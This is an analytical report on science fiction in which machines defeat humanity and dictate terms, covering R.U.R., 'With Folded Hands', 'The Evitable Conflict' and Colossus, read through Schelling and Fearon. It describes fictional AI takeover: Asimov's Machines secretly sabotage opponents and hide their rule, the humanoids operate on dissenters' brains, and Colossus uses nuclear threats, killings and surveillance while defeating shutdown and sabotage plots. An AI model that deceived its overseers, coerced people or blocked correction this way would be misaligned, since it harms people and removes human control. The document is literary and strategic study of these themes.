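# Science fiction about an AI that has defeated humanity and dictates terms

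## What it means to lose a war to a machine

Science fiction has a long line of stories in which a machine intelligence defeats humanity and then dictates how people will live. It starts with *R.U.R.* (1920), a Czech play by Karel Čapek in which factory-made workers rise up and kill almost everyone, and continues through novels, films and games to the present. In a typical scene from the American film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer broadcasts a message to the world. It has joined with its Soviet counterpart and commands the missiles of both countries. It tells people, without offering to negotiate, that they can live in peace under its rule or die.

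The vocabulary for such scenes comes partly from writing about AI and partly from the study of war. A *superintelligence* is a machine intelligence much better than any human at nearly all mental tasks, including strategy and persuasion. In an *AI takeover*, effective control over human affairs passes from people to machines, with or without a war. Machines often gain that control through *infrastructure*, the systems a society runs on, such as power, communications, transport, factories and weapons networks. The winner's *terms* are what it requires of the loser and what it promises in return. An *ultimatum* is a final demand with a stated penalty for refusal and no room for counter-offers. In an *unconditional surrender*, the winner promises nothing. John Lynn's *Leaving the Fight*, a history of surrender in Western warfare, places this at one end of a range, with surrenders that win concessions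 for the defeated at the other.

This report covers stories in which a machine has already defeated humanity, or holds an advantage that human armies and governments cannot undo. The machine need not be a superintelligence. Čapek's robots are labourers who win largely because there are so many of them. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is excluded because it kills most of one crew but does not defeat humanity. The computer in *WarGames* (1983) is also excluded because it nearly starts a nuclear war but never governs people.

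### Threats that make people act

Colossus uses threats to make people act. The American economist Thomas Schelling coined the word *compellence* for this in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence, by contrast, uses threats to keep people from acting. A deterrent threat can last indefinitely, as when one side lays a minefield and leaves the other to decide whether to enter it. A compellent threat needs a deadline that gives the victim enough time to comply but not so much that there is no need to. The side making the threat usually has to start the punishment, continue it until the other side gives way, and be able to stop it then.

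The machine also has to make a believable promise. "Move back a mile or I shoot" gives people a reason to move only if they expect no shooting afterwards and no demand for a second mile. Schelling thought such a promise was hard to prove in advance, except perhaps by a long record of keeping one's word, and a machine that has just come to power has no such record.

The machine may control the infrastructure. Schelling observed that landlords rarely throw tenants out by hand. They turn off the water and electricity and let the discomfort build up, which is slower but much less likely to provoke violence. His example from war is the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which French troops occupied in 1945 against the wishes of their allies. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The army depended completely on those supplies, and it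 withdrew. A machine that runs the power grid and the ports has the same kind of power over every city at once.

Schelling's "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, separates brute force from coercion by asking whether the victim has to cooperate. Brute force can shut people out, drive them away or kill them, but it cannot make them work or even walk. A policeman can knock a man unconscious and carry him to jail, but to make him walk there he needs a hold that hurts until the man complies. So a machine that wants people to run its mines or keep the peace has a use for terms, while one that wants only an empty planet does not.

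### Why a winner would bother with terms

Even a side that is certain to win may prefer a deal to fighting on. Paul Kecskemeti's *Strategic Surrender* (1958) examined four surrenders of the Second World War: France in 1940, Italy in 1943, and Germany and Japan in 1945. He wrote it for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. The book caused an uproar in Congress, where some members took it for a plan to surrender the United States. The science writer Michael Amrine (1958) explained what Kecskemeti had actually argued in a calmer review.

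Kecskemeti describes surrender as an agreement between winner and loser to skip the last round of fighting. The loser gives up its remaining fighting power and avoids a final rout, while the winner reaches its objective without another battle. Since the winner benefits from avoiding that battle, the loser can still bargain. In 1940 France kept part of its sovereignty, and Germany saved the time it would have spent finishing the campaign. Even the German surrender of 1945, the only truly unconditional one of the four he studies, left room for manoeuvre. Amrine relates that Admiral Dönitz's caretaker government readily surrendered to the British and Americans while its troops fought on in the east, and between two and a half and three million soldiers and civilians escaped the advancing Russians.

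Kecskemeti disliked the demand for unconditional surrender, partly because a winner who refuses to deal with the enemy's rulers may find nobody left with the authority to surrender. In 1847 the American general Winfield Scott held back from storming Mexico City for fear that the officials he needed to negotiate with would scatter. Schelling tells that story in a later chapter of his book, long passages of which appear in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). Schelling also lists what a beaten Japan could still give or refuse in 1945. Its government could order soldiers on the Pacific islands to lay down their arms, make an occupation easy or hard, and settle quickly with the Americans before the Soviet Union gained a larger role.

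Kecskemeti also saw a limit to the loser's bargaining power. He imagined a first strike that destroyed the enemy's whole military capability, forcing a surrender without a fight. Amrine put the loser's bargaining power in that case at "very close to nil". Many machines in fiction win this way.

### The arithmetic of a lost war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) put the idea in simple mathematical form. He asked why two sides don't agree on the likely result beforehand, since war leaves both with losses. In his example, two players can divide $100 or fight over it. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth an average of $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each player more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than fighting.

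Suppose two sides are fighting over a prize worth 1. One side would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would do it damage worth *c*. War is then worth *p* − *c* to that side, and it will refuse any smaller share. If that side is a machine that has nearly won, with *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.02, it will accept no share below 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, so people can keep at most 0.07. Of that, 0.05 comes from their remaining chance of winning and 0.02 from the damage they can still do to the machine. Both parts shrink as the machine gets stronger.

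| Machine's chance of winning (*p*) | Machine's cost of fighting on (*c*) | Least it will accept (*p* − *c*) | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the machine is sure to win, but fighting would destroy or forfeit something worth a fifth of the prize to it, perhaps the skills of people who would die or refuse to work. People can then hope for up to 0.20 even though they have no chance of victory. They have *leverage*, which is anything the defeated can still give, withhold or damage that the winner cares about.

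These figures are upper limits, and people may well get less. Suppose fighting on would do people harm worth 0.04. War is then worth 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 to them, so a machine that issues an ultimatum need offer only slightly more than 0.01. If the harm would exceed 0.05, they do better to accept a settlement that gives them nothing than to fight, and the harm from a threatened extermination would surely exceed 0.05. When Fearon models many rounds of bargaining in which the stronger side makes the demands, that side asks each time for the most the weaker side will accept.

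Fearon also measures the cost *c* relative to the value of the prize, so a machine that cared enormously about winning would have a tiny *c* even if the war wrecked half its factories. Human threats can work on a machine that feels no pain, but only if it cares about something it could lose. Schelling remarked in 1966 that a driver who threatens a collision to get the right of way will have no success against an unmanned vehicle.

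If some deal is always better than war, wars need an explanation. One of Fearon's two main answers is that each side has reason to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own strength. Before the war of 1904, the Japanese knew that their army was better than the Russians supposed, but the Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and explaining how they meant to win might have spoilt the plan. A machine with hidden abilities is in the same position, so a fictional one has a practical reason to destroy something before it states its terms.

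### The commitment problem

Fearon's other answer, the *commitment problem*, matters more for the defeated. It is the difficulty of making a deal when one side will later be strong enough to break it without penalty. The example below adds illustrative numbers to his model.

People and a machine divide a prize worth 1 every year. Both value each year at nine tenths of the year before, so the whole future is worth 10. Each side has an even chance of winning a war this year, but from next year the machine's chance will be 0.95. A war subtracts 1 from the people's total, and the winner takes the entire prize for good.

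If people fight now, they can expect half of the total prize of 10, minus the 1 they would lose by fighting, which leaves 4. If they wait, the machine can give them at most the whole of this year's prize, worth 1. From next year, a war would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 to them, so they would accept getting nothing rather than fight, and the machine could demand everything. Fighting now is therefore better for them than waiting. An even split kept forever would be worth 5 to each side, which is better for both than war, but nobody can make the machine keep to it next year.

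Fearon assumes that both sides understand each other's aims perfectly and would like to avoid a war, so his argument doesn't require the machine to be wicked. The weaker side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Another common explanation for war is a dispute over something that can't be divided, as control of the world seems to be. Robert Powell (2006) extended the argument to these disputes and held that they are really commitment problems too.

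Concessions make matters worse when they strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon suggests that the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and their refusal led to war. People face the same problem when a machine asks for the power stations first and promises to discuss everything else afterwards.

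A stronger side can sometimes make its promises credible by giving up part of its new strength or by finding a third party able to enforce the deal. A machine could in principle give up some of its strength, though few conquerors would choose to. It could hardly find an enforcer once it was the strongest power on Earth. People could then rely on its promises only while they still had some leverage over it or while it wanted to keep them.

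The machine may distrust people too, since they might promise to obey and later try to switch it off. Similarly, the Allies made Hitler no serious offers from January 1943 onwards and demanded unconditional surrender, largely because, according to Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, they did not believe that a deal with him could last.

### Killing, ruling, using and ignoring people

A machine that has won can do four things with the people it has beaten, and each leaves a different amount to bargain about.

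A victorious machine can kill the humans it has defeated, which solves the commitment problem without any terms. In a history that Schelling cites, Genghis Khan began his career believing that the vanquished could never be friends of the victors and had to die for the victors' safety. Human victors have tended to lose the will to keep killing, but there is no obvious reason why a machine would. Schelling pointed out that the United States could have exterminated the defenceless Japanese after 1945, with ice picks if need be, but he doubted that Americans could have kept at it once the fury of war had passed.

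A victorious machine can rule the people it has defeated, as Colossus proposes to. Terms are broadest under this kind of rule, which requires many people to obey for a long time. The machine also needs *collaborators*, humans who serve it from fear, for gain or from belief. It need not intend cruelty. The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) exist to guard people from harm, and they forbid anything with the slightest risk.

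A victorious machine can use people for their labour, their knowledge or their bodies. Genghis Khan later found captives more useful alive, and marched them ahead of his army so that the enemy would have to strike them first. How much leverage people have here depends on whether the use requires their effort. A machine that needs engineers has to keep them willing to work. The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) draw power from people who lie asleep and so cannot refuse to provide it. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer keeps five people alive in order to torture them. Schelling explained why coercion fails in such a case: if one side's pain is the other side's greatest pleasure, the victim has no behaviour to offer in exchange for relief.

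A victorious machine can also ignore people. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared a superintelligent AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without any ill will towards ants. The people might live on undisturbed, or they might die because the machine wanted the land or water for something else. In either case it would give them no ultimatum, because it wouldn't want them to do anything.

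A machine can also change which of these it wants. Čapek's robots set out to kill everyone, spare one man, and then discover that they need him because the instructions for making new robots have been burned.

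## Robots that conquer and robots that serve, 1920 to 1950

The English writer Samuel Butler imagined life under machine rule more than half a century before Čapek. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, he suggested that people were building their own successors. Machines would one day keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new machines. Butler then called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if people could no longer manage without machines, their servitude had already begun. According to his preface to *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about a country that has banned machinery, the letter was the part of the book he wrote first. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, a scholar of that country wants to stop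 the machines while people still can, because he doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on the machines' moral sense. He complains that many people would settle for the life of a pet, reasoning that the machines will "rule us with a rod of iron, but they will not eat us".

### The robots' victory in *R.U.R.*

Čapek's robots depend on people in just the way that Butler thought would make machines kind, and they kill people anyway. They are workers of artificial flesh, made on an island by the firm Rossum's Universal Robots. They live for about twenty years and cannot have children, so their numbers hold up only while the factory runs. English readers first met the play in a version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). Some details differ in David Wyllie's later and fuller translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.*

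The robots win with weapons that people gave them. When American workmen rioted and smashed robots, other people armed the robots against the rioters. Governments then bought robots as soldiers, and a newspaper in the play reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in one occupied territory. By the time the robots revolt, they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. Human births had already stopped, so people were dying out before the fighting began.

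The managers argue about whose fault it is. Dr Gall, the head of research, admits he secretly made some robots more like humans. Helena, the wife of general manager Harry Domin, had begged Gall to do it because she hoped robots who understood people would not hate them. Busman, who runs the firm's business side, points out that Gall changed only a few hundred robots, about one in a million. He blames the number of robots and the customers all over the world who kept ordering more.

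News of the revolt reaches the island by mail boat, in bundles of printed leaflets. In them, the first robot organisation orders all robots to kill every man and woman, preserve the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, and then go back to work. The managers learn what will happen to them from orders addressed to robots. The orders include no demands on people and no way for them to stay alive. This is brute force in Schelling's sense, since the robots think they need nothing from people.

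Their leader, Radius, worked in the island's library, and Helena saved him from the stamping mill, where the firm destroyed faulty robots. He had once told her that he wished to be master over people, but the orders to the robots leave nobody alive for him to rule.

### The secret of manufacture

The managers can bargain with the only written instructions for making robots, which the firm's founder, old Rossum, wrote and Domin keeps in his safe. Before the leaflets arrive, Domin tells Helena that if the revolt had reached the island, the managers would have sailed away with the manuscript on a gunboat, the *Ultimus*, and left the factory idle. "Within a month", he says, they would have been dictating terms to the robots. Once he had won, he meant to build a factory in every country and make robots of different colours and languages, trained to hate one another, so that they could never unite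 again.

By the time Domin needs the gunboat, robots have boarded it and turned its guns on the house. Busman then offers to negotiate. The robots would get the factory and the manuscript in return for letting everyone on the island leave by ship. He would tell them that without the manuscript they would die out within twenty years. Domin sees that about thirty people would escape, but the rest of humanity would never be free of the robots. He asks the others to choose between selling the manuscript and destroying it. Fabry, Gall and Hallemeier vote to sell, and Alquist, the firm's head of construction, leaves it to God.

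The manuscript gives the managers leverage only because they can burn it before the robots storm the house and take it. Neither side could trust the other to keep the bargain. Once the robots had the manuscript, they would have no reason to let the ship go. In the 1923 version, Busman suggests cheating the robots by having Domin shell the factory as soon as everyone is aboard, destroying the secret with it. Domin refuses and insists on an honest sale. His honesty would not have helped much, because the robots had no way of knowing about it and so had good reason to keep the gunboat.

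Domin finds the safe empty because Helena burned both copies of the manuscript that morning. She had heard that women were no longer having children because the robots had made people unnecessary, and she wanted the factory to close and everyone to leave. She did not know that the manuscript could save their lives, because the men had hidden the danger from her to spare her the worry.

Busman next tries to buy off the robots. He has just finished the firm's accounts, and there is half a billion in the safe. He runs out to the garden fence, waves bundles of banknotes at the robots, and dies when he touches the railing, which his own side has electrified. The robots would have had no use for the money anyway, because a younger Rossum, an engineer, had designed them to be cheap by leaving out every need that did not help them work.

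The managers overlook a better offer, which is Gall's help in reconstructing the manuscript. In the fuller translation, he and Hallemeier remember nearly all of it except how to make two essential substances. Gall used to make both from the written instructions, and he thinks that working them out again could take years. The robots have about twenty years, so they have good reason to keep him alive, but nobody tells them that they need him. Fearon's point about hidden strength applies here to the losing side, because the robots attack without learning that people can do something robots cannot.

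When the fighting is over, two robots drag in Alquist, who did not shoot. He asks them to kill him, but Radius lets him live because he works with his hands, as robots do. Alquist will build houses for the new robots that Radius expects the factory to make. He is the only person in *R.U.R.* to whom the robots give terms.

### The winners need the loser

The last act takes place a year later. The robots have dug a billion tons of coal and kept nine million spindles running, all for future generations, and they have no room left to store what they make. The factory's machines now produce only shapeless lumps of flesh, and eight million robots have died within the year. For the robots, Fearon's *c*, the winner's loss from fighting on, is the survival of their kind.

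A committee of robots comes to Alquist, who keeps them waiting and tells them to be quick. They call him "Master" and threaten to kill him if he will not give them Rossum's formula. He doesn't want to live and tells them to go ahead, but killing him would leave them with nobody to ask. They then ask what he wants for the formula, and offer him the earth and everything in it. He wants only human company, which they can't give him. He has told them to find people, and they have sent ships and expeditions everywhere without finding anyone.

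He couldn't sell them the formula even if they had something to give him, because he is a builder and has never known it. According to a summary printed with the 1923 text, the robots "saved the wrong man" and should have kept the firm's physicist. Domin's plan to withhold the secret might well have worked if he had escaped with it, because the robots are desperate within a year, although not within the month he predicted.

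The robots finally order Alquist to experiment on live robots. In the fuller translation, Damon, who heads the robot government, lies down on the dissecting table, and Alquist begins to cut but cannot bear to go on. The 1923 version leaves Damon out and puts Radius on the table. Two other robots, Primus and Helena, whom Gall had made to look like Domin's wife, are in love, and each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist takes them for a new Adam and Eve and lets them go, so the robots may survive through them without reaching a deal.

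### Conquest by free trial

Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), published in the American magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, is about a takeover that begins with a shop. In the opening pages, which Barnes & Noble reproduces, a man called Underhill is walking home, worrying about his debts, when he finds a gleaming new building on a vacant block. A sign in the window advertises "The Perfect Mechanicals", made "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Underhill sells household robots himself, so he sees the shop as a competitor.

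The new robots, the humanoids, take over the town by winning customers as a business would, with no single moment of surrender. *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021), a Schlock Value review of the story, notes that they seem to sell themselves and that no money changes hands, because each one goes out to the customer for evaluation. They do every job better than people do, and they charge nothing. They soon replace the police and the bank clerks. Human businesses fail, and owners such as Underhill sign over their property in return for complete service.

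The slogan is also the humanoids' Prime Directive, the rule that governs everything they do. It mentions obedience before protection, but the humanoids obey an order only if they think it is safe. They do the driving because people might crash. Only a humanoid can open the doors in Underhill's new house. His daughter gives up the violin because the humanoids play much better than she ever will. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, the directive ends up ruling out anything "dangerous, exciting, or new". Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, an article on the story's radio version, describes people losing the right to choose wherever the humanoids think they know what is best for them.

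Sledge, an old man who lodges in Underhill's house, explains where the humanoids came from. He invented them on a distant planet, Wing IV, after other people had used his discoveries in physics to fight a war that destroyed his world. He wanted machines that would prevent another war and that no warlord could capture and misuse, so he built their central control so that no human could interfere with it. This shut him out too, and left no way to correct the machines if their directive turned out to be a mistake.

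One control system on Wing IV runs all the humanoids. They stay with their owners constantly and watch closely for signs of distress, so resistance is hard to hide. They count unhappiness as a harm they must remove, and they treat any complaint about them as a symptom of it. Underhill therefore learns to insist that he is happy.

The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who stay unhappy. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay on Williamson and Isaac Asimov, says the operations remove the impulse to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled. When Sledge and Underhill aim a weapon at Wing IV and it fails, the humanoids operate on Sledge. He wakes up cheerful and thinks a brain tumour had made him imagine he invented them. Underhill rides home with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

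Schelling's compellence depends on a person who can choose to comply. The humanoids threaten and punish nobody, because they can change a person until the wish to refuse is gone. People therefore have less to bargain with than they had under Čapek's robots. The humanoids do not need human labour or knowledge, and they have nothing more that they are willing to give people. People cannot even withhold gratitude, because surgery can produce it.

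azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch*, a page on one of Williamson's later novels about the humanoids, traces the story to the aftermath of the Second World War and the atomic bombing of Japan. It quotes him, without giving a source, as fearing that inventions made "with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences". Sledge's work has such consequences twice, first through his physics and then through the machines he built to make up for it.

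The sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), is a novel with a different setting. Kirkus Reviews finds it more hopeful than the story. Its rebel, an astronomer named Clay Forester, ends up content with the humanoids, but only after a new machine gains control of his mind. Readers who remember what happened to Sledge may not find Forester's contentment reassuring.

### The Machines that keep quiet

Isaac Asimov took a kinder view of protective machines in "The Evitable Conflict", which the same magazine published in June 1950. ("Evitable" means avoidable.) In the story, set in 2052, four great computers called the Machines each manage the economy of one region of the Earth, and there has been no war or serious poverty for years. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices small faults that should be impossible. One industry has produced too much steel, and a canal in Mexico is two months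 late.

Byerley finds that the faults have harmed people connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. He suspects its members of trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions, and he proposes to suppress the movement. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, tells him not to bother. The Machines expect the disobedience and allow for it in their calculations. They have arranged the faults themselves so that their opponents lose influence and other people hardly suffer.

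Calvin's explanation rests on Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Troynovant notes that Williamson's directive covers the same basic points in fewer words. Calvin thinks the Machines have extended the first law from single human beings to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer without them, so they must stay in charge, even if a few people lose their positions. They must also keep their control secret, because knowing about it would hurt people's pride and might provoke resistance.

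Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks the result may be wonderful. In her view, people never controlled their own future. They were always at the mercy of the weather, the economy and war, and the Machines at least understand those forces and can use them for human good. She overlooks that the Machines, unlike a drought, identify the people trying to stop them and arrange for them to lose their jobs.

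### Consent, and whether service can be a defeat

In all three stories people choose to use the machines before the machines rule them. Čapek's customers order robots by the thousand, and Gall says that a crowd would stone anyone who tried to stop production, because the robots are so convenient. Underhill's neighbours accept a free trial. Asimov's governments follow the Machines' advice because it works. But agreeing to use a machine is different from agreeing to live under it, and nobody in *R.U.R.* agrees to live under the robots. Some of Williamson's people do sign a contract, but they cannot withdraw from it, and those who regret signing may lose the ability to feel regret. In Asimov's story most people don't know that the Machines rule them.

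In both Williamson's and Asimov's stories, machines justify their rule as protection, which leaves little room for setting or negotiating terms. A conqueror who wants tribute has to name an amount, which the losers can pay, negotiate or refuse, but a guardian who claims to act for people's good can treat their refusal as another danger to protect them from. Colossus later makes the same claim, backed by nuclear missiles, and some recent novels return to takeovers without a war.

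Calling either outcome a defeat may seem odd. The humanoids kill nobody, want nothing for themselves, and do what their inventor built them to do. Asimov's Machines have no army and leave elected officials in office. They have ended war and hunger, which no human government managed. Some people might think that well worth giving up the management of the steel industry.

The humanoids in Williamson's story have defeated humanity, even though they mean well. Sledge and Underhill fight them and lose, and nobody can dismiss them or live outside their care. Their patients' contentment is weak evidence of consent, since the humanoids would produce it whether or not people had been right to object.

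Asimov's case is harder to decide. An AI takeover has plainly happened, because the Machines now decide humanity's direction and protect their own position. Butler's test for servitude, whether people could still do without their machines, gives the same answer, since Calvin thinks humanity needs them for its peace and prosperity. Yet the Society's members keep their minds and their lives, and they remain free to argue against the Machines, though they have lost a contest they were never told about. Whether everyone else has been defeated depends on whether they would have accepted the arrangement if it had been explained to them, a question the Machines have made sure nobody will ask.

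## Colossus, 1966 to 1977

Unlike Asimov's Machines, which hide their rule from the people who live under it, Colossus announces its rule on every commercial television and radio station in the world and names the penalty for disobedience. D. F. Jones, a British writer who had been a naval commander in the Second World War, invented Colossus for his first novel, *Colossus* (1966). Universal Pictures released Joseph Sargent's film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in 1970, with a screenplay by James Bridges. In both, the American scientist Charles Forbin builds Colossus to run his country's nuclear defences, and it uses the missiles to take over the world. It takes over by making a series of demands, and people have something to bargain with at nearly every one.

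### Giving away the missiles

The President tells the world that a machine has been in charge of defending it since three o'clock that morning. People make mistakes, he explains, and nuclear weapons have made those mistakes too dangerous. In the novel he borrows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's argument that a man might walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes but could hardly do it for two hundred years without an accident. Colossus feels no fear, hate or envy, and the President promises that it cannot act unless there is a threat.

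Flashback Fanatic's *Colossus* (2026), a blog review of the film, says Colossus is meant to show the world that war is futile because the machine is sure to retaliate. An enemy has to believe that no frightened president can hold the machine back and no spy can disable it. Forbin's team therefore buries Colossus in the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor, surrounds it with deadly radiation and leaves no way to switch it off. The project does have a spy in the novel, where Jack Fisher, one of its leading mathematicians, secretly works for the Soviet Union.

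The same precautions keep Forbin out. In *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a humorous essay on film computers, Pynadath (2007) compares Colossus with HAL. An astronaut could shut down the higher functions of HAL, which a space programme built, but Colossus had no such control because the people running the military programme that built it feared the enemy more than the technology. The government could have left the launch decision with a person, or built a switch that worked only if several officials agreed. Either choice would have weakened the deterrent a little, because an enemy might hope to get at the people responsible first. The film's Forbin is too proud of his machine to dwell on this. In Jones's novel, Forbin has doubts, but the President dismisses them because he is eager to be rid of the responsibility.

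### A line to Guardian

Soon after Forbin activates it, Colossus prints the warning "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM". The Soviet Union has built Guardian, a computer with the same job. The CIA had noticed a large Soviet defence project without learning what it was, but Colossus can give the project's location to within a few miles, which Forbin did not know it could do.

Colossus asks for a communication line to Guardian. The blog Sci Fi Film Fiesta (2020) notes that the request reads like a direct order, which nobody had programmed Colossus to give. Forbin refuses and tells it not to ask again. Half an hour passes without another request, and his staff conclude that they are still in charge. The President then approves the link because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do and assumes that his experts can stop Colossus from sending secrets.

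The two machines begin with 2 × 1 = 2. They move through mathematics so fast that one onlooker compares it to doing five years at Caltech in fifteen seconds. They then settle on a language that no human can read. In the novel, Colossus also improves on the current theory of gravitation.

Colossus needed people to connect it to Guardian, the Soviet computer. It had not yet threatened anyone, so they might have kept refusing without consequences, though refusing might equally have brought on the missile launches sooner. Both governments granted this first request without thinking to ask for anything in return, and the connection gave Colossus an ally.

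### Ten minutes to comply

The two leaders soon fear that the machines are trading military secrets and agree to cut the line at the same moment. Forbin and Kuprin, the scientist who built Guardian, can only hope that the machines will not be too disappointed. Colossus searches for another route, fails to find one and demands the line back. The President refuses. When Colossus replies that action will be taken, the President tells it to obey its superiors. Jovial Jay writes in *Colossus*, an article for the website RetroZap, that the scientists think the machine is bluffing.

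Colossus launches a missile at an oil complex in Siberia, and Guardian launches one at an air force base in Texas. The flight to Siberia takes about ten minutes. This is a nearly pure case of what Schelling called compellence. The punishment is already on its way, its flight time sets the deadline, and the leaders can meet the demand by reconnecting a cable. The machines can still call off the punishment, because each can shoot down the other's missile.

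The engineers restore the line in time for Colossus to intercept the missile headed for Texas. The other missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town, and Soviet officials say as many as six thousand people may have died. In the novel the machines intercept both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands.

The President had some reason to guess that Colossus was bluffing, since nobody had ever seen it kill, but nobody made that guess again. Once the missiles were in the air, he was probably right to give in, because holding out would have lost Texas too and left the machines with the rest of their weapons. The leaders would have done better to think before they cut the line, when they might have asked each machine what it would do.

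Both governments then lie to the public. The Americans report a missile test that went wrong, and the Soviets report a meteorite. The lies may prevent a panic, but they leave resistance to a small group of officials and scientists, whom Colossus can easily watch.

### The scientist it keeps and the scientist it kills

Forbin arranges to meet Kuprin secretly in Rome. Colossus demands to know where Forbin is, his staff tell it, and it orders him home. The machines need only one person who understands how they work, so they force Soviet agents to kill Kuprin by threatening to destroy Moscow. In the novel, Guardian has several of its scientists killed because it no longer needs them.

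Colossus cannot fire a pistol or guard a door, so it depends on collaborators who act from fear. The agents have to weigh one man's life against a whole city, and it is hard to blame them. But the same reasoning will justify obeying almost any later order, as long as obeying does less harm than the loss of a city.

After Forbin comes home, Colossus monitors him day and night through cameras and microphones. It plans his meals and exercise, corrects the way he mixes a martini, and sets him to work building it a voice. He asks for privacy in one situation after another, and it refuses each time until he says that he needs a woman. It asks how many nights a week he requires one. When he answers "Every night", it replies that it asked what he requires, not what he wants, and he settles for four.

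Cleo Markham, a senior scientist on the project, poses as Forbin's mistress so that she can carry messages between him and the outside world. Colossus agrees not to watch them in bed, and they eventually fall in love. The essay *Colossus*, on a University of Southern California website, criticizes the film for turning an expert on the machine into a messenger and for its lingering shots of her body.

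Forbin is the only person in the film who wins anything from Colossus by negotiation. He succeeds because he presents his private nights as something he needs in order to keep working. He might have asked for more, since Kuprin was dead and Colossus would have found Forbin hard to replace. A threat to stop work would have had some force, although Colossus could have responded by threatening a city.

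### The dummy triggers

Forbin uses the private nights to plan a rebellion. He thinks Colossus has grown too powerful to overload, and that no one can break into it because his own team spent eleven thousand man-years making that impossible. But people still service the missiles, so he proposes that the crews replace each trigger with a dummy. The missile will fly, but the warhead will not explode. The American and Soviet governments work together on the plan, which will take three years.

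Such a plan is hard to keep secret for so long. If Colossus has a one in a thousand chance of noticing something each day, the plotters have a 97 per cent chance of getting through a month undetected, but only a 33 per cent chance of getting through three years. If the daily risk is one in two hundred, their chance over three years drops below half of one per cent. The real odds would be worse, because Colossus keeps getting smarter. Even disabling nine-tenths of the warheads would give people little protection, because Colossus could still destroy cities with the rest.

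Colossus then orders both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. The crews have to do this by hand, one missile at a time, which lets them fit the dummies much sooner and seems to solve the problem. The President decides that without its weapons Colossus is "just a souped-up adding machine". Some of Forbin's colleagues also try to overload it with a program disguised as a routine test.

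Colossus survives the overload and tells Forbin about it over a game of chess. It has judged the attempt deliberate, and military police are shooting the men who organised it as it speaks. Jovial Jay identifies the men as Dr Fisher and Dr Johnson. Colossus has the bodies left in view for a day before cremation. It tells Forbin that he may live if he obeys.

Colossus has also known about the dummy triggers and let the work continue. In the film, the plotters discuss them in the White House, in a room full of telephones and screens that Colossus can probably use. Jones's plotters are more careful. They send all their messages by courier because Colossus has tapped even the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it still finds them out. The overload attempt works against the missile plan, because it gives Colossus a reason to suspect everyone just when the service crews need it to trust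 them.

The plotters could have obeyed for years and waited for a better chance. But Colossus would have grown stronger meanwhile, so they had the same reason to act early as the weaker side in Fearon's commitment problem.

### The voice of World Control

Colossus orders every commercial broadcaster to connect to its system by ten o'clock on a Friday, when it will state its intentions for the future of mankind. It calls itself the voice of World Control and offers people "the peace of plenty and content" if they obey and "the peace of unburied death" if they don't.

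Colossus then explains that it let the sabotage go on so that people would learn from experience, and it sets off nuclear warheads in the United States and the Soviet Union, killing thousands. It says that it had to kill them to establish control and save millions later, and that under its absolute authority it will solve famine, overpopulation and disease.

The punishment is much larger in Jones's version. After the announcement to the world, while Forbin is arguing with Colossus about its plans, he learns that there has been a nuclear explosion at an American missile base and that Colossus has destroyed Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. Disarming American warheads did not protect American cities, because the machines could still use Soviet ones.

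Written versions of the film's speech differ. *The Forbin Project* (the film channel TCM's page on the film) and Sci Fi Film Fiesta both have "unburied death", while some plot summaries have "unburied dead". A difference later in the speech affects the argument. In TCM's version, Colossus claims that being dominated by a machine is "not as bad for human pride" as being dominated by other people, which means only that people will find the machine's rule less humiliating. IMDb has "humankind" instead of "human pride", which would mean that people are better off altogether. TCM's wording fits better with the sentence before it, in which Colossus says that people will lose only "the emotion of pride".

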